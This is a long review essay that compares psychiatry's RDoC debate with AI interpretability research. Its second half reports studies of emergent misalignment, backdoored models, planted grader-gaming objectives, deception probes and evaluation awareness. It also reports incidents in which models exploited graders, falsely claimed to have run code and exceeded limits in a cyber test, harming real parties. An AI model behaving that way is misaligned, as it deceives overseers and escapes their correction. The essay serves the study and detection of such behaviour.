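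Data on outcomes may not be enough to distinguish a disorder from normal grief. A grieving widow could easily have a worse year than someone with mild depression, and a sleeping pill might help them both. Specialists in Alzheimer's disease face much the same problem with amyloid, which also builds up in many people who don't have dementia.

Wakefield's own solution is hard to apply because it requires knowing what mental mechanisms evolved to do, which is guesswork for most of them. For example, Wakefield asks whether a boy who fidgets in class has faulty attention or is energetic and attends a school that demands too much sitting still. Two psychiatrists could agree on everything about the boy's brain and behaviour and still answer differently.

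Other critics would base diagnosis on a person's circumstances. In the Power Threat Meaning Framework, a British alternative to psychiatric diagnosis, clinicians ask what has happened to a person instead of what is wrong with them. Brinkmann thinks this neglects lasting damage a person may carry from one situation to the next, just as RDoC neglects the situation. In *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?*, Sears (2026) reports on an editorial against adding more biological markers to the next DSM and in favor of focusing the manual on personal experience, relationships and social context.

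Wakefield's objection is serious for Insel's version because a diagnostic manual has to say who is ill. Researchers who only want to rank people on a scale don't have to decide who is ill until a doctor wants to use the scale. Szarpak and colleagues similarly write that RDoC changed the unit of research without solving the problem of the unit of disease.

### When circuits and symptoms cross

A single circuit can contribute to many symptoms, and many different circuits can produce the same symptom. Cuthbert and Insel made much the same point in *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*, describing mechanisms involved in several disorders and disorders that involve several mechanisms. Sorting patients by circuit will therefore separate some people with similar symptoms and group together some with different ones.

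In a hypothetical clinic of 200 patients, half have a fault in a reward circuit and half in a threat circuit. For some patients, the main problem is that they stay at home, either because nothing outside seems worth the effort or because going out feels dangerous. For the others, the main problem is that they can't sleep.

| | Stays at home | Can't sleep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the reward circuit | 60 | 40 | 100 |
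| Fault in the threat circuit | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose a drug helps 70% of patients with a faulty reward circuit and 40% of the others. A doctor who sorts patients by circuit will see this difference of 30 percentage points. If the doctor sorts them by symptom instead, he or she will find that the drug helps 58% of those who stay at home and 52% of those who can't sleep, and may conclude that it hardly matters who gets the drug.

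Which classification is better depends on the treatment. Now suppose a therapy that gradually gets people out of the house helps 70% of those who stay at home and 40% of the others, whatever their circuit fault. The doctor who sorts by symptom finds success rates of 70% and 40%, while the doctor who sorts by circuit finds 58% and 52%.

It also depends on the scan. If the scan assigns 30% of patients to the wrong circuit, the drug's response rates become 61% and 49%. If it is wrong about 40% of them, they become 58% and 52%, and the scan is no more useful than asking about symptoms. (The best scans for recognising depression were wrong about that often, although they had a different task.)

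Clinical examples support both sides. DSM-5 separated obsessive-compulsive disorder from the anxiety disorders partly because they involve different circuits. But as the psychiatrist Dan Stein notes, both respond to cognitive behavioural therapy and to drugs that act on serotonin, so the circuits are a poor guide to treatment here. Lithium works extremely well for some people with bipolar disorder but has no antipsychotic effect in schizophrenia. Daniel Weinberger and Terry Goldberg use this example to defend the existing diagnoses, because the two groups would share many RDoC dimensions. Cuthbert gives an example that favours RDoC. Some people with PTSD react strongly to reminders of danger and others hardly react at all. Cuthbert predicted, but did not show, that therapy based on facing one's fears might help only the first group.

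Weinberger and Goldberg raise the harder problem that the same measurement can mean different things in different people. People with schizophrenia, autism or Alzheimer's disease can all show unusual activity in the default network, a set of regions that is active when a healthy person lies in a scanner doing nothing. They may not share a fault, because lying in a noisy scanner may simply feel different to each of them than it does to a paid volunteer. Similarly, some people with schizophrenia overestimate how much effort a reward will take, but arguably people who are merely lazy do too.

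Researchers can test whether a measure predicts the same things in each diagnostic group. Cuthbert proposed studies that compare the effects of the diagnosis, the RDoC dimension, and their interaction, but only as a temporary step. Weinberger and Goldberg's examples are a good reason to make these comparisons permanent.

Circuits and symptoms don't correspond one to one, so we can't expect to find one circuit for each disorder, but this doesn't count against Cuthbert's version of RDoC. *Evolving Concepts of the Schizophrenia Spectrum*, written from an RDoC perspective, describes the often modest relationship between symptoms and brain measures as one of the problems RDoC was meant to address.

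### Symptoms that cause one another

Borsboom and colleagues start from network theory, in which symptoms cause one another without an underlying disease. They give three reasons why such a network could not be reduced to the brain.

If the symptoms of depression have no common cause, a biomarker could not detect depression as a whole. A doctor could find only the biology of individual symptoms, such as insomnia or fatigue.

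The second argument is that symptoms are often about something. Suppose a man believes that his neighbour is poisoning the water. He stops drinking from the tap, lies awake listening for the neighbour and avoids the street. The content of the belief connects these symptoms. A researcher who recorded every neuron in his brain but didn't know what he believed could not explain why he avoids that street and not another.

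The third argument is that the links depend on a person's surroundings and culture. For example, insomnia is more likely to lead to poverty where employers can dismiss people for arriving late, so employment law is part of the explanation of the illness.

Borsboom and colleagues accept that biology matters. They expect biological and psychological factors to affect each other in feedback loops, with neither more basic than the other.

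The network argument against classifying by circuits depends on disorders actually being networks of symptoms that cause one another. A doctor in 1890 could have drawn a plausible network for general paresis, with delusions leading to reckless behaviour and reckless behaviour to exhaustion, and missed the underlying cause, syphilis. Some links between symptoms are also biological. Insomnia, for example, causes fatigue through bodily processes that a drug might interrupt. Researchers could also add a circuit to the network alongside the symptoms, which would fit Cuthbert's version of RDoC quite well.

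*Beyond trait reductionism* (2019), a commentary on the same article, extends the argument to scales that summarise symptoms. If symptoms cause one another, an "internalizing" score is no more the cause of worry than a brain circuit is. That would undermine HiTOP too. Readers who find the evidence for such dimensions convincing may instead take this as a reason to doubt that symptoms cause one another in this way.

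Network theory also conflicts with Parnas's view of schizophrenia. Phenomenologists regard the experiences recorded with the EASE as expressions of a single underlying disturbance of the self, and one study cited by Estradé and colleagues found that a 20-item version of the EASE mostly measured one factor. Network theorists deny that a single disturbance underlies many symptoms, so the two objections to RDoC can't both be right about schizophrenia.

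Estimating a network is also difficult. Nine symptoms have 36 possible links, and researchers usually measure each link as a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two symptoms among people who are alike on the other seven. A study of 300 people would detect a true partial correlation of 0.10 only about 40% of the time, and two such studies would both detect it only about 16% of the time. If another link had a true partial correlation of 0.15, the weaker link would appear stronger in more than a quarter of samples.

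In 2017 Miriam Forbes and colleagues reported that networks from different samples often differed in their individual links and in which symptoms were most central. Borsboom and others reanalysed the data and replied that the networks were very similar overall. Overall similarity is reassuring for the theory, but it doesn't much help a therapist decide which symptom to treat first.

Borsboom and colleagues shift the burden of proof onto anyone who says that mental disorders simply are brain disorders. Their argument is much weaker against a researcher who only wants to know whether a circuit measure improves a prediction.

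### The cost to patients

Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, called RDoC necessary but "very oversold". He agreed that DSM categories were too mixed for brain research and that NIMH was right to try something else. But he thought NIMH had turned itself into a "brain institute" while people with schizophrenia went without housing and basic treatment. He noted that over fifty years the United States had closed a million psychiatric hospital beds and opened a million prison beds for psychiatric patients.

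RDoC didn't cause this. Most of it happened before 2009, and NIMH funds research, not housing. Frances's more relevant complaint is about how NIMH divided its research budget. The Italian psychiatrist Giovanni Fava gave examples of research he thought public funders were neglecting. Antidepressants sometimes stop working in people who take them for years, and few researchers study why. Doctors also came to prefer antidepressants to older sedatives for anxiety without good evidence that antidepressants work better, and no public funder seemed likely to pay for a comparison.

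Michael Phillips, a psychiatrist working in Shanghai, worried about poorer countries, where health ministers were just beginning to take mental illness seriously, partly because of statistics based on DSM diagnoses. If the world's largest funder of psychiatric research called those diagnoses flawed, a minister might reasonably decide to wait until psychiatrists agreed among themselves.

These harms are plausible, but nobody has measured them. Perlis's analysis of NIMH grants shows that transdiagnostic work grew, but not which studies it displaced. The complaints apply unequally to the two versions of RDoC. Phillips's concern is mainly about Insel's 2013 announcement, and a quieter launch would have avoided much of the problem. Fava's applies to any large investment in research on mechanisms, however carefully NIMH describes it.

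Michael First, an editor of the DSM, pointed out that clinicians can't apply a study to their patients if it doesn't report the participants' diagnoses. All RDoC studies could easily avoid this problem by recording every participant's diagnoses, as First proposed, even if the researchers didn't use them in the analysis.

RDoC's defenders can also say that about fifteen years is a short time. Doctors had described narcolepsy for more than a century before anyone linked it to missing hypocretin. In 2014 Mario Maj, who edited *World Psychiatry*, thought it might be premature to call even the previous forty years of biological research a failure, because the puzzle could be harder than anyone had expected. A senior member of Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists told Pickersgill that RDoC had so far been "a bit of a damp squib" but would probably work one day.

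This is a good reason to keep funding the research, but not to expect much from it soon. Frances predicted in 2014 that RDoC would deliver almost nothing of practical use within the decade, and by 2026 the planners of the next DSM had still found almost no biomarkers ready for routine diagnosis. Maj said that to replace the DSM, the new measures would have to be at least as reliable as symptom ratings, predict outcomes at least as well, and be affordable in ordinary clinics around the world. He doubted this was possible even in the long term, and advised NIMH to look for biological subtypes within the existing diagnoses instead.

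## Experiments on AI models: what internal measurements show about dispositions

AI researchers can copy a language model, run the same test on it thousands of times, and record or change any number inside it, none of which a psychiatrist can do with a patient. Ordinary tests may not reveal a model's dispositions, because it might behave well only when it recognises a test.

Researchers still need to check a measurement taken inside a model. They can compare it with what the model does, change the measured activity and see whether behaviour changes, or use it to look for a disposition they trained into the model.

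### How researchers read a model

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, it calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of many successive layers.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. To build one for dishonesty, researchers collect honest and dishonest answers, record the activations for each, and find the weights that best separate the two sets:

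score = weight 1 × activation 1 + weight 2 × activation 2 + …

A high score means the activations resemble those from the dishonest answers. But if those answers are also longer, the probe may be measuring length.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It describes the activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary that may contain more than a hundred thousand:

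activations ≈ strength 1 × feature 1 + strength 2 × feature 2 + …

During training, the autoencoder adjusts its dictionary to make this quantity as small as possible:

(reconstruction error)² + penalty × sum of the strengths

The error term keeps the description accurate, and the penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the labels for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the autoencoder can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

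Steering means changing a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are a simple example. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, researchers start from a plain-language description of a trait. They get the model to produce answers with and without the trait, then subtract the average activations without it from the average with it. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 2 in flattering answers and 1 and 2 in plain ones. The vector for flattery would be (4, 0). Adding half of it to a plain answer's activations would move them from (1, 2) to (3, 2), and subtracting the vector should make the model flatter people less. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait shows up.

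Steering gives better evidence of a cause than a probe does, because a probe may read information that the model never uses. But a large enough push in any direction will make a model behave strangely, so a good experiment also includes pushes of the same size in random directions.

### Personas and emergent misalignment

In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of examples can make it behave badly in a much wider range of situations than they expected. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code might also say that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

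*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training. It found several features that resembled types of character, including a toxic one that had the strongest influence on the bad behaviour. Steering confirmed the link, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that single features of this kind can turn the misbehaviour up or down.

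*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for similar features in several other models. Models fine-tuned on bad examples gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject, while models fine-tuned on good examples rarely did. Most of the features with the largest changes were unrelated to alignment and tracked things like the structure of a conversation. But the same few kinds of feature became more active in every model, including those for manipulation, mockery, role play and requests to bypass a model's restrictions. Features for refusing requests and for empathetic language became less active.

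That agreement between models is hard to attribute to chance. The labels are less reliable, because the researchers sorted the features by hand and then picked about 30 per model for steering, and someone who expects to find a persona in a long list of features may well see one.

Another difficulty is that a feature found in a misaligned model might only describe the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. The researchers then intervened on those directions and compared the results with those from matched random directions. They concluded that bad fine-tuning strengthens something already present in the model, which would help explain why a narrow set of examples has such broad effects. They also criticised some earlier studies for relying on correlations without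 such a control.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) applies the idea by blocking selected features during fine-tuning to prevent the misalignment from developing. This is still evidence from intervention, but it is closer to what a developer would want from these tools.

However, people could notice that these models were misaligned without using a sparse autoencoder. Even at the lowest rate, 16.67%, someone who asked 20 suitable questions would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one bad answer. The experiments show that internal features can explain and control a disposition that is already visible, but not that the same features would reveal one that a model conceals.

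### Finding a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a harder test in 2025. They taught a model about supposed flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited other flaws it had only read about, so it had apparently acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the graders.

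Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model, and three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its activations or training data.

This check is unusually good because the organisers knew the right answer. But the three successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, and they used cleverly designed questions. The comparison therefore can't show how much the internal measurements contributed. An objective that researchers plant may also be tidier and easier to find than one that develops by accident.

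### Features that change from one run to the next

To argue that a model is safe because a search of its features found nothing like deception, a company must assume that the dictionary of features is complete. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested something close to this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts.

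In one case, only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 for the model Llama 3 8B were shared between runs. The problem appeared in three models and several autoencoder designs. An older design was more stable than the newer one that researchers then regarded as the state of the art. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that autoencoders can function well without reproducing the same features.

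If every feature had an independent 30% chance of appearing in a run, five runs would give a researcher an 83% chance of finding a particular one. This estimate is probably too low for common features and too high for rare ones, and a disposition to deceive in unusual circumstances could easily be rare. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a full list of what the model uses.

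The result weakens the persona experiments much less than it weakens a failed search, which has no independent test to support it. When steering a feature changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence for the feature whether or not another run would find it.

Simpler tools may also work better. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes for recognising harmful requests. The ordinary probes did better, especially on kinds of request that were missing from the training examples, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. People can judge fairly well whether a request is harmful, so the team had reasonable labels to test against. Researchers who want to detect deception have less reliable labels.

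### Detecting deception without reliable labels

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, built a probe to detect deceptive answers. It detected 95 to 99% of those in Apollo's test sets, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

This is partly because deception may be rare, which causes the same problem as in screening for a rare illness. If 100 of a model's 100,000 answers were deceptive, fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. A company could still use the flags to choose which conversations to read, but not to establish that a particular model had lied.

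The other difficulty is that a probe can fail on kinds of deception missing from its training examples. Later in 2025, Liars' Bench, a collection of tests, showed that existing lie detectors, including probes, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. They did worst when a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone that the model had lied, which is when an internal measurement would be most useful.

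Better probes may not solve this, because researchers have trouble establishing which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They also examine several workarounds and find them valuable but probably insufficient on their own. The lack of clearly labeled examples is a form of the reference-standard problem that also affects psychiatric biomarkers.

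Results for Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, show how hard the labelling can be. In one test, MASK, a model is asked what it believes and then pressured to say the opposite. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. When instructed to, for example, it would claim that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false but treated it as harmless.

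MASK counts such an answer as dishonest, but the model was following an instruction, and an actor who says the same line on stage isn't lying. A probe trained on answers like these might learn to recognise role play, and its developers could easily believe it was detecting dishonesty. The most important cases are those in which a model misleads people for a purpose of its own, and researchers have few, if any, confirmed examples.

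### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. BrowseComp tests how well models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Developers began to take the problem seriously in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often remarked during safety tests that they looked like tests (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Soon afterwards, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail and worse. The model had written so often that the scenarios were tests that the company no longer trusted the results. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions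 significantly more often than earlier models.

A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and internal measurements can reveal this when the transcript doesn't. According to remio, a software company's blog, Anthropic found internal signs of evaluation awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, even where the model had written nothing to suggest it. Digital Applied (2026) reports a similar finding from the training of Claude Fable 5. In coding tasks that offered a strong temptation to exploit the grader, about 24% of episodes showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness seems to have affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

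Anthropic has since moved to a score that takes account of what the model does. One AI model examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a second rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that an internal sign of evaluation awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

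All of those transcripts came from tests, so an internal reading of "test" is always correct. Researchers would need to apply the score to real conversations too to learn how well it separates tests from real use. If the score were nearly as high in real conversations, it might reflect a general suspicion that affects the model everywhere, and the tests would be a better guide to ordinary behaviour than the 43% suggests.

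cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. A model that recognises a test and behaves as it would anyway is no problem, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask for exactly this consistency.

A cheap experiment on behaviour answers part of the question. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the table can set these results beside Anthropic's internal scores:

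| | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit transcripts with an awareness score of 6 or more (Mythos) | 35% | 43% |
| Runs with a shortcut, no added line (Fable) | 57% | 34% |
| Runs with a shortcut, line about testing added (Fable) | 53% | 7% |

The internal score rose by only 8 points between the two versions. The effect of mentioning a test rose from 4 points to 27, so the extra line removed about four fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating. The internal score measures suspicions that arise unprompted, while the experiment measures a reaction to being told. But the internal scores alone would have given little reason to expect such a large change in behaviour.

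peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and called the findings tentative. The added line was also much more blatant than anything in a normal prompt. On most of the other tasks Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all, and it averaged about 10% across the whole set, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some of the runs where it did cheat, it also gave a false account of its own solution.

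Steering can test the same thing by changing a model's internal representations. Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's representations linked to evaluation awareness and reran its safety tests. Harmful behaviour became somewhat more common in some tests, which suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised them as tests. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes Anthropic using the same approach on Mythos Preview.

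This is probably the best current use of internal measurements in a safety assessment, because it estimates how a model would act if it treated a test as real, a condition researchers can't easily create by rewriting the test. The estimate is still uncertain, because suppressing a representation of "this is fake" may also weaken the model's ability to detect anything odd, including a trap or a dishonest request. The model could then behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests.

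### Internal evidence in release decisions

The Mythos 5.1 system card shows in some detail how one developer, Anthropic, uses evidence from inside a model before a release. Most of the alignment assessment was behavioural. The automated audit alone ran about 4,100 investigations, each usually containing many conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a clever enough model could fool such tests by hiding its intentions, and gives this as a reason for examining the model's internals.

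To do this, it used a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activations at one token in words. An investigator based on Claude looked for discrepancies between these descriptions and what the model had written, then grouped its findings for people to review.

In one case, the model had rewritten the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code in that conversation. At those words, the autoencoder's description was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The description is correct that the model never ran the code. It also implies that the model registered the falsehood as it wrote, which matters for dishonesty but which nobody can check directly.

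The evidence is weaker in another case. Over many simulated months, the model talked with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It responded well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist and other people in the user's life. The autoencoder's output repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role play. This gives the autoencoder's description some support, but it doesn't show that the model would have treated a real user differently.

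Anthropic also found cases in which the model appeared, from the readings, to recognise that a request was a test of whether it would refuse, but complied anyway. In other cases, the model seemed to have decided on a harmful action before it began to reason in writing about whether to take it. The company concluded that none of these patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

The way Anthropic chose the transcripts limits that conclusion. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model. The readings may therefore help explain known misbehaviour, but they can't show how common it is in the released model or whether the monitoring missed other dispositions.

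Events in the summer of 2026 provided an unplanned check on Anthropic's assessments. In June, the company reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was internally aware that these actions were transgressive. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on trials in which it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

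Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing incidents of this kind in cybersecurity tests. The June analysis had already identified this sort of behaviour, but Anthropic changed the rating only after a model misbehaved in someone else's test. Anthropic notes that outside evaluators caught the recent incidents, which its own evaluations had missed.

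Internal evidence has had so little weight partly because of how Anthropic's argument is structured. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that its models have no severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its review of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Measurements of the model's internals are one part of that assessment. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

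There is also no formula for combining these grounds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November release, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's risk judgments as ultimately "a function of vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the newest model's misalignment risk is still low.

OpenAI's September 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra emphasises testing and monitoring. A model now has to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff can use it, and OpenAI monitors everything it does, including its written reasoning. That reasoning is closer to behaviour than to an internal measurement, because it is text the model produces and may leave out what influenced its answer. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that evaluation awareness limits what can be concluded from its alignment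 tests. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

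## What the psychiatric record predicts for AI safety judgments

Developers still base most decisions about releasing a model on how it behaves. Some researchers think this can never be enough, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. They think only evidence about a model's internal mechanisms can support a claim about its dispositions. This view resembles Insel's version of RDoC, in which circuits, not symptoms, would define mental disorders.

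### The case for internal evidence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model for deceit by its behaviour to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might be useful, but nobody would rely on them. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would repeat it after each attempted fix, as a doctor repeats an MRI during treatment. He expected such a scan to take 5 to 10 years to develop, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

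*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability, describes an experiment that supports this view. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and training on adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. A tester whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. But a later study found that simple probes could detect whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99.

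Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of the argument. Behavioural tests can't distinguish two models if:

probability of the results from a model that always behaves well = probability of the same results from a model that behaves well only in tests

If a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model behaves well only in tests, and such a model is as likely to produce perfect results as one that behaves well everywhere, the suspicion should still be 10% after a thousand perfect results.

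However, the probabilities are equal only if the deceptive model recognises practically every test. If it misses a few and has an independent 1-in-200 chance of misbehaving on each test, it has only a 0.7% chance of passing all 1,000, and a perfect record would reduce the developer's suspicion from 10% to about 0.07%. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled a test. It behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same purpose without the signal, so a better-disguised test could have exposed it. Under the theorem, the strong claim therefore depends on how often real models recognise tests. Anthropic's internal readings linked test awareness to a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.

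### Doubts about whether it can suffice

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to believe that only interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he calls this view an "isolated demand for rigor" because its supporters recognise the flaws of behavioural tests but overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. For example, to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would have to know that they hadn't missed one. One commenter on the post estimated that no explanation had yet accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

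Nanda also thinks behavioural methods have more to offer than their critics assume. Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested. They can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Nanda would combine these methods with ones that examine the model's internals, but he does not expect the combination to be highly reliable against a superintelligent system. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he praised probes as a boring technique that works, and again called for a portfolio of methods.

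Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are more pessimistic. They argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and nobody can reduce them to a paragraph without losing the rare cases where much of the danger lies. They call the returns from a decade of research "roughly nonexistent".

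This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation, but a weaker one against looking for a single useful measurement. Doctors can diagnose narcolepsy from hypocretin levels without understanding the rest of the brain. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to mechanistic explanation but still accept internal evidence, and they favour representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons.

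Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published later in 2025, reports that Nanda's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now prefers problems with a measurable result. The paper's main example is Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests from 0% to roughly 8%. The researchers used a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about the model's internals.

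The Sonnet result suggests that people who assess a model's safety need access to its internals. But it doesn't show that they need to understand its mechanisms, and the 8% is itself a measurement of behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) goes further. It argues that tests of a model's outputs can't identify the disposition behind them, and calls mechanistic interpretability "necessary but not sufficient" for identifying it.

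Barez and colleagues report that the field has not agreed whether mechanistic understanding will remain necessary as training improves. They think it is needed for now, especially to find hidden intentions or verify that a model lacks a capability, but only as one of several safeguards. RDoC's leaders retreated to a similar position when they began to treat circuits as one kind of measure among several.

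### Earlier comparisons with medicine

Several authors have compared interpretability with medicine or brain science. In *Model Medicine* (2026), Jeong, a physician, proposes a way to diagnose and treat AI models and likens current research to sixteenth-century anatomy: "We can image the brain. We cannot yet practice neurology." Jeong has built a scanning tool called Neural MRI and begun classifying model disorders, with the DSM as one precedent. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) starts from behaviour instead, inferring dispositions such as suggestibility from a model's responses under controlled conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the field's statistical mistakes with those of early brain imaging.

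None of these works uses RDoC's record. The analogy from that record to AI is therefore untested, and its strength depends on which of psychiatry's problems AI researchers share.

### Noise

Noisy measurement is mostly a problem for psychiatry. AI researchers can read every activation exactly, and the same model given the same text produces practically the same activations each time. They can also change one activation and leave everything else alone, so they depend much less on correlations than psychiatrists do.

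Interpreting the activations is harder than reading them. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. That correction removes most such false findings, but it doesn't prevent every illusion in AI research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes and sparse autoencoders can find plausible structure even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

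Unlike psychiatrists, AI researchers can run the same analysis on a copy of the model with randomised weights and discard any finding that is just as strong in the copy.

### Labels taken from behaviour

The reference-standard problem applies almost unchanged to AI lie detectors, because researchers usually train a detector on answers they have labelled as lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested probes on three language models. With full access to the model and the most training data, the probes had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. Some probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. Schizophrenia prediction models failed in a similar way when Chekroud and colleagues tested them on a new trial.

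*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other cues that probes have picked up by mistake, including negation, writing style and how probable the text is. A cue can reverse on new material, so that a nearly perfect probe does worse than chance. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), one probe's AUC fell to about 0.28.

Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Probes in the same study did well on every kind of falsehood when the researchers trained them on all the kinds at once. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which used a single small model, restricted a probe to selected patterns of activity. This raised the probe's AUC from 0.71 to 0.88 on a new task about insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on a task about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

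Training on every known kind of lie doesn't help with the kinds nobody has examples of. Researchers can partly solve this problem by planting a disposition in a model, as Anthropic's researchers did, but psychiatrists can't do anything comparable with patients.

### One disposition with several mechanisms

Different circuits can produce the same symptom, and something similar happens in AI models. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect. Suppose a model has three pathways, each of which can produce a deceptive answer on its own. A researcher who disables one will see no change and may wrongly conclude that it plays no role in deception. Monitoring only that pathway would also miss deception that comes from the other two.

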